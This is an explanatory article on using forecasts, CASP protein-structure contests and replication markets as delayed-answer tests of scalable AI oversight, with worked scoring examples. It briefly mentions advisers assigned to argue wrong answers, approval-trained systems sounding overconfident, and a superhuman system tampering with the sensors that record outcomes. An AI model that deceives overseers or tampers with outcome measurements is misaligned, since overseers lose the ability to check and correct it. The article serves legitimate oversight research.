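# Forecasts and other questions with delayed answers as tests of AI oversight

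## The problem these tests address and how they work

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise an AI that is more capable than they are at the task. It is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, the same training produces a model that sounds truthful whether or not it is, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

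*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) distinguishes two uses for an oversight method. It can supply a better training signal than raw human ratings, or it can catch false or harmful output from a model already in use. In both cases, a person or weaker model, called the overseer, has to accept, reject or correct an answer. The adviser is the AI whose answer or argument the overseer sees. In the simplest arrangement, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and responds to the overseer's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an ordinary user deciding whether to believe a chatbot is in the same position as this overseer. In debate, a rival method, two advisers argue for opposite answers and the overseer picks between them.

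Such oversight methods are hard to test. A fair test needs a question that the overseer cannot answer alone, an adviser who knows more, and a correct answer for scoring the result. If the adviser knows more than everyone in the laboratory, nobody there can write the answer key, so nobody can tell whether the overseer has accepted the truth or a well-argued falsehood.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a class of tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One of their examples is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The delay was tolerable in physics, but Bowkis and colleagues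 worry about safety research, where a mistaken verdict could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anybody finds the mistake. They write that, for now, researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than humans.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test oversight without an answer key. It uses a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without help from the more capable group, which then marks the result. For instance, people who can't program might supervise a coding model, and software engineers would mark its work. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

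*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a protocol with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and then the experts check whether they were right. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt without the experts' check, because nobody will be able to provide that check for a model that outperforms the best experts.

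Their trial used a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. For the QuALITY questions, participants had five minutes, which was not enough time to read the story. Participants could question the assistant however they liked.

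| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

So even a method as crude as plain conversation beat both the unaided human and the unaided model. It also raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, but the answers the assisted group as a whole was most certain of were right only 81% of the time. Oversight has to prevent people from confidently accepting wrong answers, and the researchers could count these cases only because they had the answer key.

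The trial departed from the full protocol in several ways. It used existing answer labels instead of live experts, and it showed participants the correct answer after each question. The researchers also left out two of the ten people they had hired, who scored 84% and 89% without help. Both outperformed the model, so including them would have violated the sandwiching requirement that the model do better than unaided participants.

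Michael and colleagues created the knowledge gap artificially. Each judge answered a two-choice question about a science-fiction story they had not read, while the debaters had the full text and could reveal short quotations from it. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates between humans and in 74% of human consultancies, where the consultant had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so the judges must have learned nearly everything they knew by the end from the debaters.

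Both designs need someone who already has the answer, which limits what they can test. The capability gap, meaning how much more accurate the adviser is than the unaided overseer, can be no wider than the gap between the overseer and the best human available to mark the answers. Cotra replied that if a technique works in several fields and for people at several levels of skill, there is no particular reason to expect it to stop working just as the model passes the best human. She may be right, but sandwiching cannot test that extrapolation. Experts may also become unable to provide reliable labels before models reach that point. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the expectation that future models will work on problems too technical, or spread over too many disciplines, for any single person to verify.

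A second weakness is that experimenters who hold the answer key can tune a method to it, even unintentionally. On each pass through the outer loop, they learn something about which tricks produce the marked answers. Bowman and colleagues looked for learning among their participants and found little, with accuracy rising by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. That check doesn't cover any tuning by the researchers themselves, who chose the interface and instructions after extensive pilots.

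The answer key can also be wrong. Michael and colleagues found that some of their questions were arguable and some of the marked answers were mistaken, so a judge was in effect predicting what the question's writer had in mind.

### Letting events supply the answer

A delayed-resolution question needs no expert to do the marking. Nobody knows the answer when the overseer judges the question, and a later event, such as an election or a laboratory measurement, settles it. This is called the question's resolution, and the time between the judgment and the resolution is called the horizon.

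Cotra's proposal already contained a version of this idea. Cotra asked what researchers should do once a model is better than all humans at something, such as picking stocks, and suggested comparing two models. One would learn from the feedback of market analysts with AI assistance, and the other from hindsight about which shares had gone up over a year. The comparison would show whether the analysts' feedback had drawn out everything the model could do. Cotra wanted to use hindsight only as a check during research, and thought it frightening to depend on outcomes for training superhuman systems, which might eventually tamper with the cameras and sensors that record those outcomes. Michael and colleagues also remark that debaters on unsettled scientific questions might one day propose real experiments for the judge to carry out. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using finished research whose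 results appeared after the AI's training data ends, which falls between sandwiching and a live question.

These suggestions differ in who could know the answer when the overseer judges.

In the story debates, the experimenters had the hidden answers, so they could score each session at once and pick questions of a suitable difficulty. They chose questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds' access to the story but all readers got right with unlimited time.

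In a backtest, experimenters choose a past date, try to restrict the AI to information from before it, and ask about events between that date and the present. The events themselves determine the correct answers, so the test isn't limited by what experts know, and experimenters can score the AI's answers immediately. But they can also tune the test to outcomes they already know. The whole design also depends on preventing leakage, which is when information about the outcome reaches the AI, and this can easily happen.

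Full blindness requires an answer unknown to everyone. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests AI forecasters only on questions about future events that had no known answer when forecasters submitted their probabilities. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this approach the gold standard and add that the wait for answers can last months or years. A test that uses an unpublished measurement is only partly blind, because one laboratory knows the result, although the overseer, the adviser and the people running the test do not.

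With a question of the fully blind kind, an oversight experiment takes four steps.

1. The researchers fix the question and the rule that will resolve it. Karger and colleagues generate many of theirs from a template and a public dataset: will the number of protests in Niger, as a named conflict database counts them, rise by at least 10% by a given date? They ask each such question at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. Loose wording is costly because nobody can repair it afterwards without knowing whom the repair favours. Even on Metaculus, a forecasting platform with professional editors, about 8% of questions end in annulment for ambiguity or other faults, according to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*. The question must also be open enough to be worth asking. A prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs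 AI agents to define every relevant term and to avoid questions whose answers are almost certain.

2. The overseer states a probability alone. This first number is the baseline, and taking it first may improve the second one. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI presented its answer before the person had attempted the problem.

3. The overseer sees the adviser's answer or argument, questions it if the protocol allows, and states a second probability. The researchers record the adviser's own probability as well, since without it they cannot tell how large the capability gap was. They can even test dishonest advice without knowing which advice is dishonest. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss that decides which side the adviser must defend will put the adviser on the wrong side half of the time, whatever the truth turns out to be.

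4. After the resolution, the researchers score all the probabilities against the outcome.

In the third step, overseers may improve just by thinking about a question a second time, even without advice. Giving some overseers a second look but no adviser helps separate this effect from the effect of the advice.

### Scoring the probabilities

The usual score for the fourth step comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote at the US Weather Bureau that meteorologists had quarrelled over the checking of forecasts for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

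$$\text{Brier score} = (f-o)^2$$

The score for a set of questions is the average of the scores on each question. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The score has a property that an oversight experiment badly needs: a forecaster does best by stating an honest probability. Suppose an overseer believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $f$. With probability $p$ the event happens and the score is $(f-1)^2$; otherwise it is $f^2$. The score that the overseer should expect is therefore

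$$p(f-1)^2+(1-p)f^2$$
$$=(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $f=p$. An overseer who puts the probability at 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 50%, and 0.30 if they report 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when, as here, only reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

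Other scoring rules share this property. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability they had given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round of argument. This rule penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A judge who gave the right answer only a 1% chance would lose about 6.6 points, compared with 1 point for a judge who gave it 50%. Under the Brier score, the 1% judgment would score 0.98, only about four times the score for 50%.

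Here is a made-up test with three questions. Each cell gives the stated probability that the event will happen, followed by its Brier score.

| Did it happen? | Overseer alone | Adviser | Overseer after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% (0.25) | 90% (0.01) | 80% (0.04) |
| No | 60% (0.36) | 20% (0.04) | 40% (0.16) |
| No | 30% (0.09) | 70% (0.49) | 60% (0.36) |
| Average | 0.233 | 0.180 | 0.187 |

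The capability gap is 0.053, and the advice improved the overseer's score by 0.047, seven-eighths of the gap. But on the third question, the overseer started closer to the truth than the adviser, and the advice moved them away from it. We can only tell whether the overseer was gullible or reasonably trusted a usually better source that happened to be wrong by averaging over many questions.

Averages are comparable only when the forecasters face the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the point about the percentage of correct answers: a perfect record means little if the questions ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The Brier score has the same weakness, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where it enters. Sort $N$ forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts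 of $f_k$, and the events in it happen with frequency $\bar o_k$. Across all the questions the frequency is $\bar o$. Then

$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster. It is largest, at 0.25, when half of the events happen. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not, and it lowers the score. (Textbooks call this term "resolution", which is unrelated to the resolution of a question.) Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and it raises the score.

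Suppose an overseer gives ten events an 80% probability, and seven of them happen, and gives ten others a 30% probability, and two of them happen. Nine of the twenty events happen, so uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The groups' frequencies, 70% and 20%, are each 25 points from the overall 45%, so discrimination is 0.25² = 0.0625. Each stated probability is 10 points too high, so calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The Brier score is 0.2475 − 0.0625 + 0.01 = 0.195.

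An adviser with real knowledge to pass on should raise the overseer's discrimination. One who is merely persuasive can push the overseer's probabilities toward 0 or 100% without improving discrimination, which increases calibration error. Something like both effects occurred in the trial by Bowman and colleagues. On MMLU, the assistant raised individual accuracy by 18 points, but participants' calibration error, measured as an average absolute difference, doubled from 6 to 12 points.

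Brier scores can still mislead in a contest, because strict properness concerns a forecaster's expected score, and someone who mainly wants to finish first may do better by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who faces many questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks either side is equally likely to win the presidential election. If the forecaster picks a winner and answers every other question as if that result were certain, they are equally likely to get a very good score or a very bad one. This gives them a better chance of finishing first than reporting their honest probabilities would. Researchers who pay or rank their overseers should therefore reward average scores, as Michael and colleagues tried to do by asking participants to maximise their average over all their debates.

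Getting enough questions is the harder problem. Suppose the true average difference between two sets of forecasts is 0.02, and the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.01, half the true difference, takes 400 independent questions. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, says it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Questions that depend on the same election or recession are not independent, so a set full of them provides less information than its size suggests.

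## Protein structure prediction before the answer is published

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what it does in a cell depends on that shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA fairly easily, but measuring the shape can take a laboratory months or years. Every two years since 1994, a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well researchers can compute the shape from the sequence. Entrants predict structures that a laboratory has measured but not published, or is still measuring. Before CASP, researchers mostly tested their methods on published structures, and *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* warns that such tests may bias predictions toward the known results even when researchers are careful.

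In one CASP category, entrants estimate how accurate other groups' predictions are while the measured structure is still secret. This is close to a test of oversight, though nobody designed CASP as one. The groups that predict structures act as the adviser, the groups that judge the predictions act as the overseer, and CASP later scores both.

### One target, from offer to score

In the 2022 round, Shuze Lu and Wenhua Zhang offered CASP a bacterial protein called TsaB as a target. *Protein target highlights in CASP15*, by Alexander, Durairaj and colleagues, includes the two donors' account. They had crystallised TsaB together with a partner protein and recorded how the crystal scattered X-rays. Turning such a recording into a structure often requires a rough guess at the shape to start from. Lu and Zhang found a good enough guess for the partner among known structures, but not for TsaB. They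 solved TsaB with a predicted structure released in the public AlphaFold Database in November 2022, after that summer's contest. So even the donors seem not to have had the finished structure when the entries came in. An AI prediction also helped produce the structure used to judge the entries, although the X-ray data limit the harm this can do, because a wrong guess fits them badly.

CASP requires donors to keep a structure out of papers, preprints, conference material and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, until the prediction phase ends. The organisers publish the sequence. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, automatic servers usually have 72 hours to respond and human teams have two weeks. Each may submit up to five structures. Groups that estimate the accuracy of the predictions then get two days. In the 2026 round, donors had to deliver their data by 1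 September so that independent assessors could compare them with the predictions. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the part of the contest they judge.

Some targets never resolve. In 2022 the organisers released 98 targets and cancelled five of them, about 5%, because no structure was ready in time. Metaculus annuls a somewhat larger share of its questions.

One common accuracy measure is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". It comes from laying the predicted chain over the measured one and counting the amino acids that land close to where they should. The count uses four tolerances, in ångströms (one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom):

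$$\text{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the largest percentage of amino acids that any overlay of the two structures can bring within $d$ ångströms of their measured positions. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and 100% within 8, the score is 83.75 out of 100. For TsaB, 60 predictions scored above 95, and the best scored 97.95.

### Three advances and a plateau

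According to CASP, entrants first computed the overall fold of most proteins correctly in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold2, a deep-learning system from DeepMind, produced many structures of single proteins that were about as accurate as laboratory ones. CASP ranks groups by Z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations an entry lies above the average for its target. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* gives AlphaFold2's total as 244 and the runner-up's as 92.1. In 2022 entrants applied the same techniques to complexes, which consist of several chains bound together, and accuracy on complexes rose by 31%.

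The 2024 round brought no such jump. The organisers' report, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), lists 110 groups from 22 countries, which made more than 128,000 submissions on 101 targets from 56 laboratories. The best predictions of single proteins were hardly more accurate than in 2022. The organisers attribute this to the measurements, which are too uncertain to show much further improvement. That explanation does not cover complexes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. For RNA, deep learning did no better than older methods, and both failed when no related structure was available to copy from.

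A flat score can mean that the methods have stopped improving or that the measured structures used as the answer key are too imprecise to show further improvement. One target in 2022, a fruit-fly protein, had a flexible loop whose position the laboratory could not determine, and the researchers who supplied the target suspected that this capped the possible score at 70 to 76. For three targets in 2024, an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to the measured structures. When an adviser is this accurate, some of its apparent errors are errors in the answer key.

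The first results of the 2026 round, CASP17, are out. CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups during the season, 34 of which had entered accuracy estimates. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua on 30 November, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin placed first in several tasks, including single proteins, complexes and accuracy estimation. These rankings cannot show whether accuracy has risen since 2024.

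### Judging other groups' predictions

CASP has included accuracy estimation since its seventh round, in 2006, and *New prediction categories in CASP15* reports that more than 70 methods competed in 2020. The overseers are almost all computer programs. For each predicted complex, they estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the overall shape will match the measured structure, and they give a separate score for the interfaces, where the chains touch. They can also rate individual amino acids at the interfaces.

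The crudest way to estimate the accuracy of predictions before the answer is published requires no biology. A program compares each prediction with all the others for the same target and scores it higher the more it resembles them. The assessors of the 2024 round used this consensus method as a baseline. In *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (a "model" here is a predicted structure), Fadini, Studer and Read (2025) tested accuracy estimates for 13,640 predictions of 41 complexes. Only a few of the roughly 25 qualifying methods beat the baseline, and those also relied on consensus to varying degrees.

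CASP measures how much accuracy a user loses by trusting an estimate. The loss is the true score of the best available prediction minus the true score of the one that the estimator ranked first. For interfaces, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the consensus baseline had a median loss of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the best entrant did slightly worse.

Losses on some targets were far above the average. In *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16*, by Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues (2025), leading groups explain what went right and wrong. On one target, 58% of the predictions had roughly the right shape, and a consensus program picked the best of them. On another, T1218o, the largest cluster consisted of wrong predictions, which the program scored highly because they resembled each other. Its loss was 0.635 on a scale of overall similarity that also runs from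 0 to 1. The same group built a second program that samples evenly from large and small clusters. It did much better on at least one target where a small cluster was right, with a loss of 0.003 instead of 0.377. Across all targets, however, the two programs' average losses were almost identical, at 0.122 and 0.123.

Another group's program compared the entries with predictions it had generated itself, instead of counting votes, and came first for overall shape. Its worst failure was T1249v1, a protein with two alternative shapes. The group's software had generated the right one, but AlphaFold2's confidence score ranked it low, so all five reference structures the program used were wrong. The program then chose an entry with a similarity of 0.377 to the true structure when one with 0.979 was available. An overseer who checks an adviser against a second source gains little if both tend to make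 the same mistakes. Most of the successful predictors in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold, so agreement among them was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent entries would have been.

Consensus methods also need many predictions to compare, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that a method requiring hundreds is of no practical use to someone who has only one. In earlier rounds, the organisers exposed such methods by releasing a few predictions first and the full set later. If a program then changed its scores for the first few, it was scoring them by comparison with the others. The 2024 assessors recommend bringing back this two-stage release.

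### The best predictors' own confidence

AlphaFold supplies an estimate of accuracy with each structure, so CASP can compare that estimate with those of outside methods. In 2024 the organisers gave estimators a pool of AlphaFold2 predictions for each target, usually about 8,040, and asked them to find the five best. For single proteins, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a median loss of about 0.05 for the best outside methods and about 0.02 for AlphaFold2's confidence estimate. These losses are in LDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the distances between nearby atoms match those in the experimental structure.

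The assessors, Fadini and colleagues, scored the same task on a mixture of measures and got a different result for single proteins, where most outside groups did better than AlphaFold2's confidence estimates. The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement, since AlphaFold2's developers trained it to predict its own LDDT. For complexes made of different chains, which are harder, the assessors found that AlphaFold2's confidence estimates did better than the outside groups.

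No group was very good at finding the best structure in the pool. The assessors found that the best choice any group made for each target had an average true rank of 147th by overall shape and 62nd by interface quality. These ranks make the choices look worse than they were, because some pools contained many nearly identical structures. On the other hand, a real user would not know in advance which group would choose best for each target.

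AlphaFold3, the successor system, was even harder to improve on. When the assessors used its own confidence to rate 130 of its predictions at the interfaces, it ranked among the top outside methods. It did best on LDDT and a related measure, and less well on measures specific to contacts between chains. One group, PLMfold, seemed to have made AlphaFold3's confidence scores more accurate, but the advantage disappeared when the assessors removed three of the 93 structural units in the test.

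The outsiders are improving, though. Between 2022 and 2024, the correlation between the leading groups' estimates and the true local accuracy at interfaces rose from 0.50 to 0.67, computed in the same way. General-purpose AI is further behind. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested coding agents that can predict structures reasonably well with access to databases, but they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

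For single proteins, CASP has stopped testing outside estimates of a predicted structure's accuracy because the predictors' own estimates are consistently reliable. This is a rare case of people deciding from evidence to trust an adviser's estimates of its own errors, and the evidence came from years of comparison with sealed answers. A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't necessarily deserve the same trust, because AlphaFold was trained to estimate its error correctly, whereas a system trained on human approval may be rewarded for sounding more certain than it should.

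### What an oversight test could borrow

Oversight tests could most usefully copy CASP's division of labour. Dozens of unconnected laboratories supply the questions and hold the answers, entrants submit their predictions before the answers are available, and people who are not competing do the scoring. A developer running its own oversight test would find it hard to match this independence. CASP does have ties to its entrants. In 2025 Google DeepMind made a one-time gift to keep it running for about a year, according to a report by the news site STAT relayed by the forum user boboviz (2025). But a funder could hardly bias results that depend on other people's unpublished measurements.

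CASP's ranking rule is less suitable for testing overseers, because an overseer's bad mistakes need to count. In most rankings, the assessors replace negative Z-scores with zero, so a terrible entry scores the same as an average one. An estimator that is exactly average on every target would score zero, while one that alternates between 1.5 standard deviations above average and 1.5 below would average 0.75 points per target, even though the two are equally good overall. This leniency may suit a contest meant to encourage new methods.

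A measured structure also makes scoring unusually easy because it consists of coordinates, which software can compare with thousands of predictions in many ways. Assessors still have to decide which measures matter, and some proteins, such as T1249v1, have more than one correct shape. A plan or research argument that an AI system might submit for human approval has no coordinates, so it can't be scored this way.

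Entrants also wait months for the published results. In the 2026 round, an entrant who met a two-week deadline in mid-May would have waited about six months, and one who met the last deadlines in August would have waited more than three. Targets are also scarce. CASP has collected about 1,300 in sixteen rounds, or about 80 per round, and it depends on donors, whom it invites to co-author a paper in return. It now prefers molecules on which AlphaFold3 struggles, and says this narrower focus makes good targets harder to find. The preference also changes what the test measures, because an overseer who sees only the adviser's hard cases should be more suspicious than one who sees ordinary work.

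CASP differs most from scalable oversight in that its overseers are not weaker than its advisers. Many overseers run AlphaFold themselves, and in 2026 the team that came first in accuracy estimation also led several rankings for structure prediction. Predicted structures also come without arguments in their favor, so the contest provides no evidence about whether people can resist a persuasive wrong answer.

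Researchers could add that part by entering the contest, which is open to anyone. People with no training in structural biology could choose among a few predictions for each target, first alone and then after an AI adviser argues for one of them, and submit their choices within the two days allowed. With 41 complexes, as in 2024, and a standard deviation of 0.2 between targets, the standard error of the average would be about 0.03. One round could therefore detect only a fairly large effect of the advice, and the next round would come two years later.

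## Forecasting whether published studies will replicate

A published study in psychology or economics is an argument, unlike a predicted protein structure, which comes without one. Its authors know the work in detail and want readers to believe the result. A reader deciding whether to believe them is in much the same position as the overseer in a consultancy, except that the reader can't ask questions.

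A replication tests a reader's judgment of a published claim. Other researchers test the same claim on new data, and forecasters can state beforehand how likely it is to hold up. In large replication projects, only about half of the claims have replicated, so a reader who believed every claim would be wrong about half the time.

### How a replication market works

In a replication market, researchers trade contracts that each pay, say, $1 if a planned replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. A trader who thinks success is 70% likely should buy at any price below 70 cents and sell at any price above it, so the market price roughly represents the group's probability. A market with a few dozen traders may have nobody to trade with at a given moment, so a program called a market maker always offers to buy and sell. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to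 predict the outcomes*, give the usual pricing rule:

$$\text{price}=\frac{e^{s/b}}{e^{s/b}+1}$$

Here $s$ is the number of contracts the program has sold so far, minus those it has bought, and $b$ sets how slowly the price moves. With $b=50$, the value they used, the price starts at 50 cents. The trader who believes in 70% profits on average by buying about 42 contracts, which raises the price to 70 cents, and would lose on average by buying more. Somebody who has noticed a flaw in the study can then profit by pushing the price back down. (Viganola and colleagues' own markets were not about replications but about 22 new hypotheses, all tested on one online gaming platform, and their traders predicted the results poorly.)

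In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four early projects that ran such markets. Participants, who had the original paper and the replication plan, first answered a survey about each finding and then traded for 10 days to two weeks with real money at stake. In three of the projects, a replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction at the 5% level. The fourth, Many Labs 2, which used much larger samples, set a stricter threshold. A price or average survey answer of at least 50% counts as a prediction of success.

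| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The gap between 73% and 66% could easily be chance, although the markets' average error was significantly smaller. In economics, answering "yes" every time would have done as well as either method.

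Participants trusted the literature too much. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Traders' doubts were usually justified, since 28 of the 31 findings with final prices below 50 cents failed to replicate. However, 25 of the 72 findings priced at 50 cents or above also failed. Gordon and colleagues point out that some of those 25 may be true findings that the replication missed.

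A much simpler method, using only the original study's p-value, predicts replication nearly as well as the markets. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. In the pooled data, findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the others 28%. Predictions based only on this cut-off would have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets. The blog Replication Index reached a similar conclusion about such a rule in *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021). Market prices do contain some extra information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the p-value rule. But when Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues ran another market, in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026), the correlation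 was only 0.43, and they concluded that carrying out replications is much more informative than forecasting them.

Non-experts also predict replication better when they are told how strong the original evidence was. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* reports on 233 people without a doctorate in psychology who judged whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time without this information and 67% of the time with it. This comes close to an oversight experiment, because people judged claims with and without help and could be scored against actual outcomes. However, the help was an accurate statistic, and nobody tried to mislead them.

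### The SCORE programme

In 2019, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began funding a much larger test called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). The aim was to find out whether people or algorithms could quickly estimate which claims deserve confidence. The nonprofit Center for Open Science reports in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that 865 researchers took part. The center coordinated the sampling of claims and the replications, and other teams led the rest. The claims came from 3,900 papers published in 62 social-science journals between 2009 and 2018. Two teams collected human forecasts, and three built automated systems. The main results came out on 1 April 2026.

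Tyner and colleagues (2026) report the replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They randomly selected 1,500 of the 3,900 papers as candidates, started work on 198 and finished 164. Their choice of which to start depended on cost, equipment and which researchers were interested, so the last steps were not random. Psychology's share rose from 24% of the papers sampled to 35% of those retested. By the usual criterion of a significant result in the same direction, 49% of the 164 papers replicated. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

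One human team, Replication Markets, used paid surveys and markets like those described above. The other, repliCATS, used small groups. Participants assessed a claim, discussed it and then assessed it again, and the researchers combined the judgments mathematically. The dataset paper *repliCATS-SCORE* covers 4,000 claims and includes both rounds of judgments, participants' written reasons and the results of 38 methods of combining the judgments. An oversight researcher could use this record to study how other people's arguments change someone's forecast.

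The Center for Open Science gives the accuracy of the two human methods as 76% and 78%, which are the best results from several ways of scoring each method. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports medians of 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). The medians are the better guide for new claims, because users wouldn't know in advance which way of scoring would be most accurate.

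Although the two teams made forecasts for 3,000 papers, Mody and colleagues could check them against only 37 replications. With so few, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 7.5 percentage points, and the difference between 76% and 78% is a single claim. The two methods also had the same median AUC, 0.76. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated scored higher than a randomly chosen claim that failed, and guessing gives 0.5.

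Expertise seems to help less than one might expect. SCORE also ran a study of claims from early COVID-19 research, and *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reports no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced participants. That complicates building a sandwiching experiment from this material, because the more experienced participants may not know enough more than the beginners to advise them.

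The three automated systems did worse than the people. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, used quite different techniques, including simulated markets in which programs trade with each other, models based on features of a paper, and analysis of the structure of its argument. They had many human judgments but few replication outcomes to work with, and they designed the systems to predict what human experts would say. The systems' scores were distributed somewhat like the experts' scores but did not separate the claims that replicated from those that failed.

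This resembles the worry about training AI on human approval. But the experts here were right about 70% of the time, so a system that had copied their score for each claim would also have had some ability to tell claims that replicate from those that don't. These systems apparently reproduced the general pattern of the experts' scores but missed what distinguished one claim from another.

A system that predicts replication well might stop doing so once grants depend on its scores. The AI Snake Oil newsletter post *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* argues that researchers could then easily change the wording that such models rely on.

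### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

Many of SCORE's replication outcomes were still secret in 2025, and the Center for Open Science used them for a public contest between automated methods. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and their Brier scores determined the prizes. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams received the text of the claim, data about the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They also had several hundred earlier replication outcomes for training.

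| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams better than 0.25 | Claims that replicated | Top fifth of scores: replicated | Bottom fifth: replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (October 2025) | 10 | 132 | 0 | 52% | 4 points more than bottom fifth | – |
| 2 (November 2025 to January 2026) | 15 | 130 | 15 | 55% | about 78% | about 33% |
| 3 (April to June 2026) | 15 | 41 | 8 | 46% | 61% | 29% |

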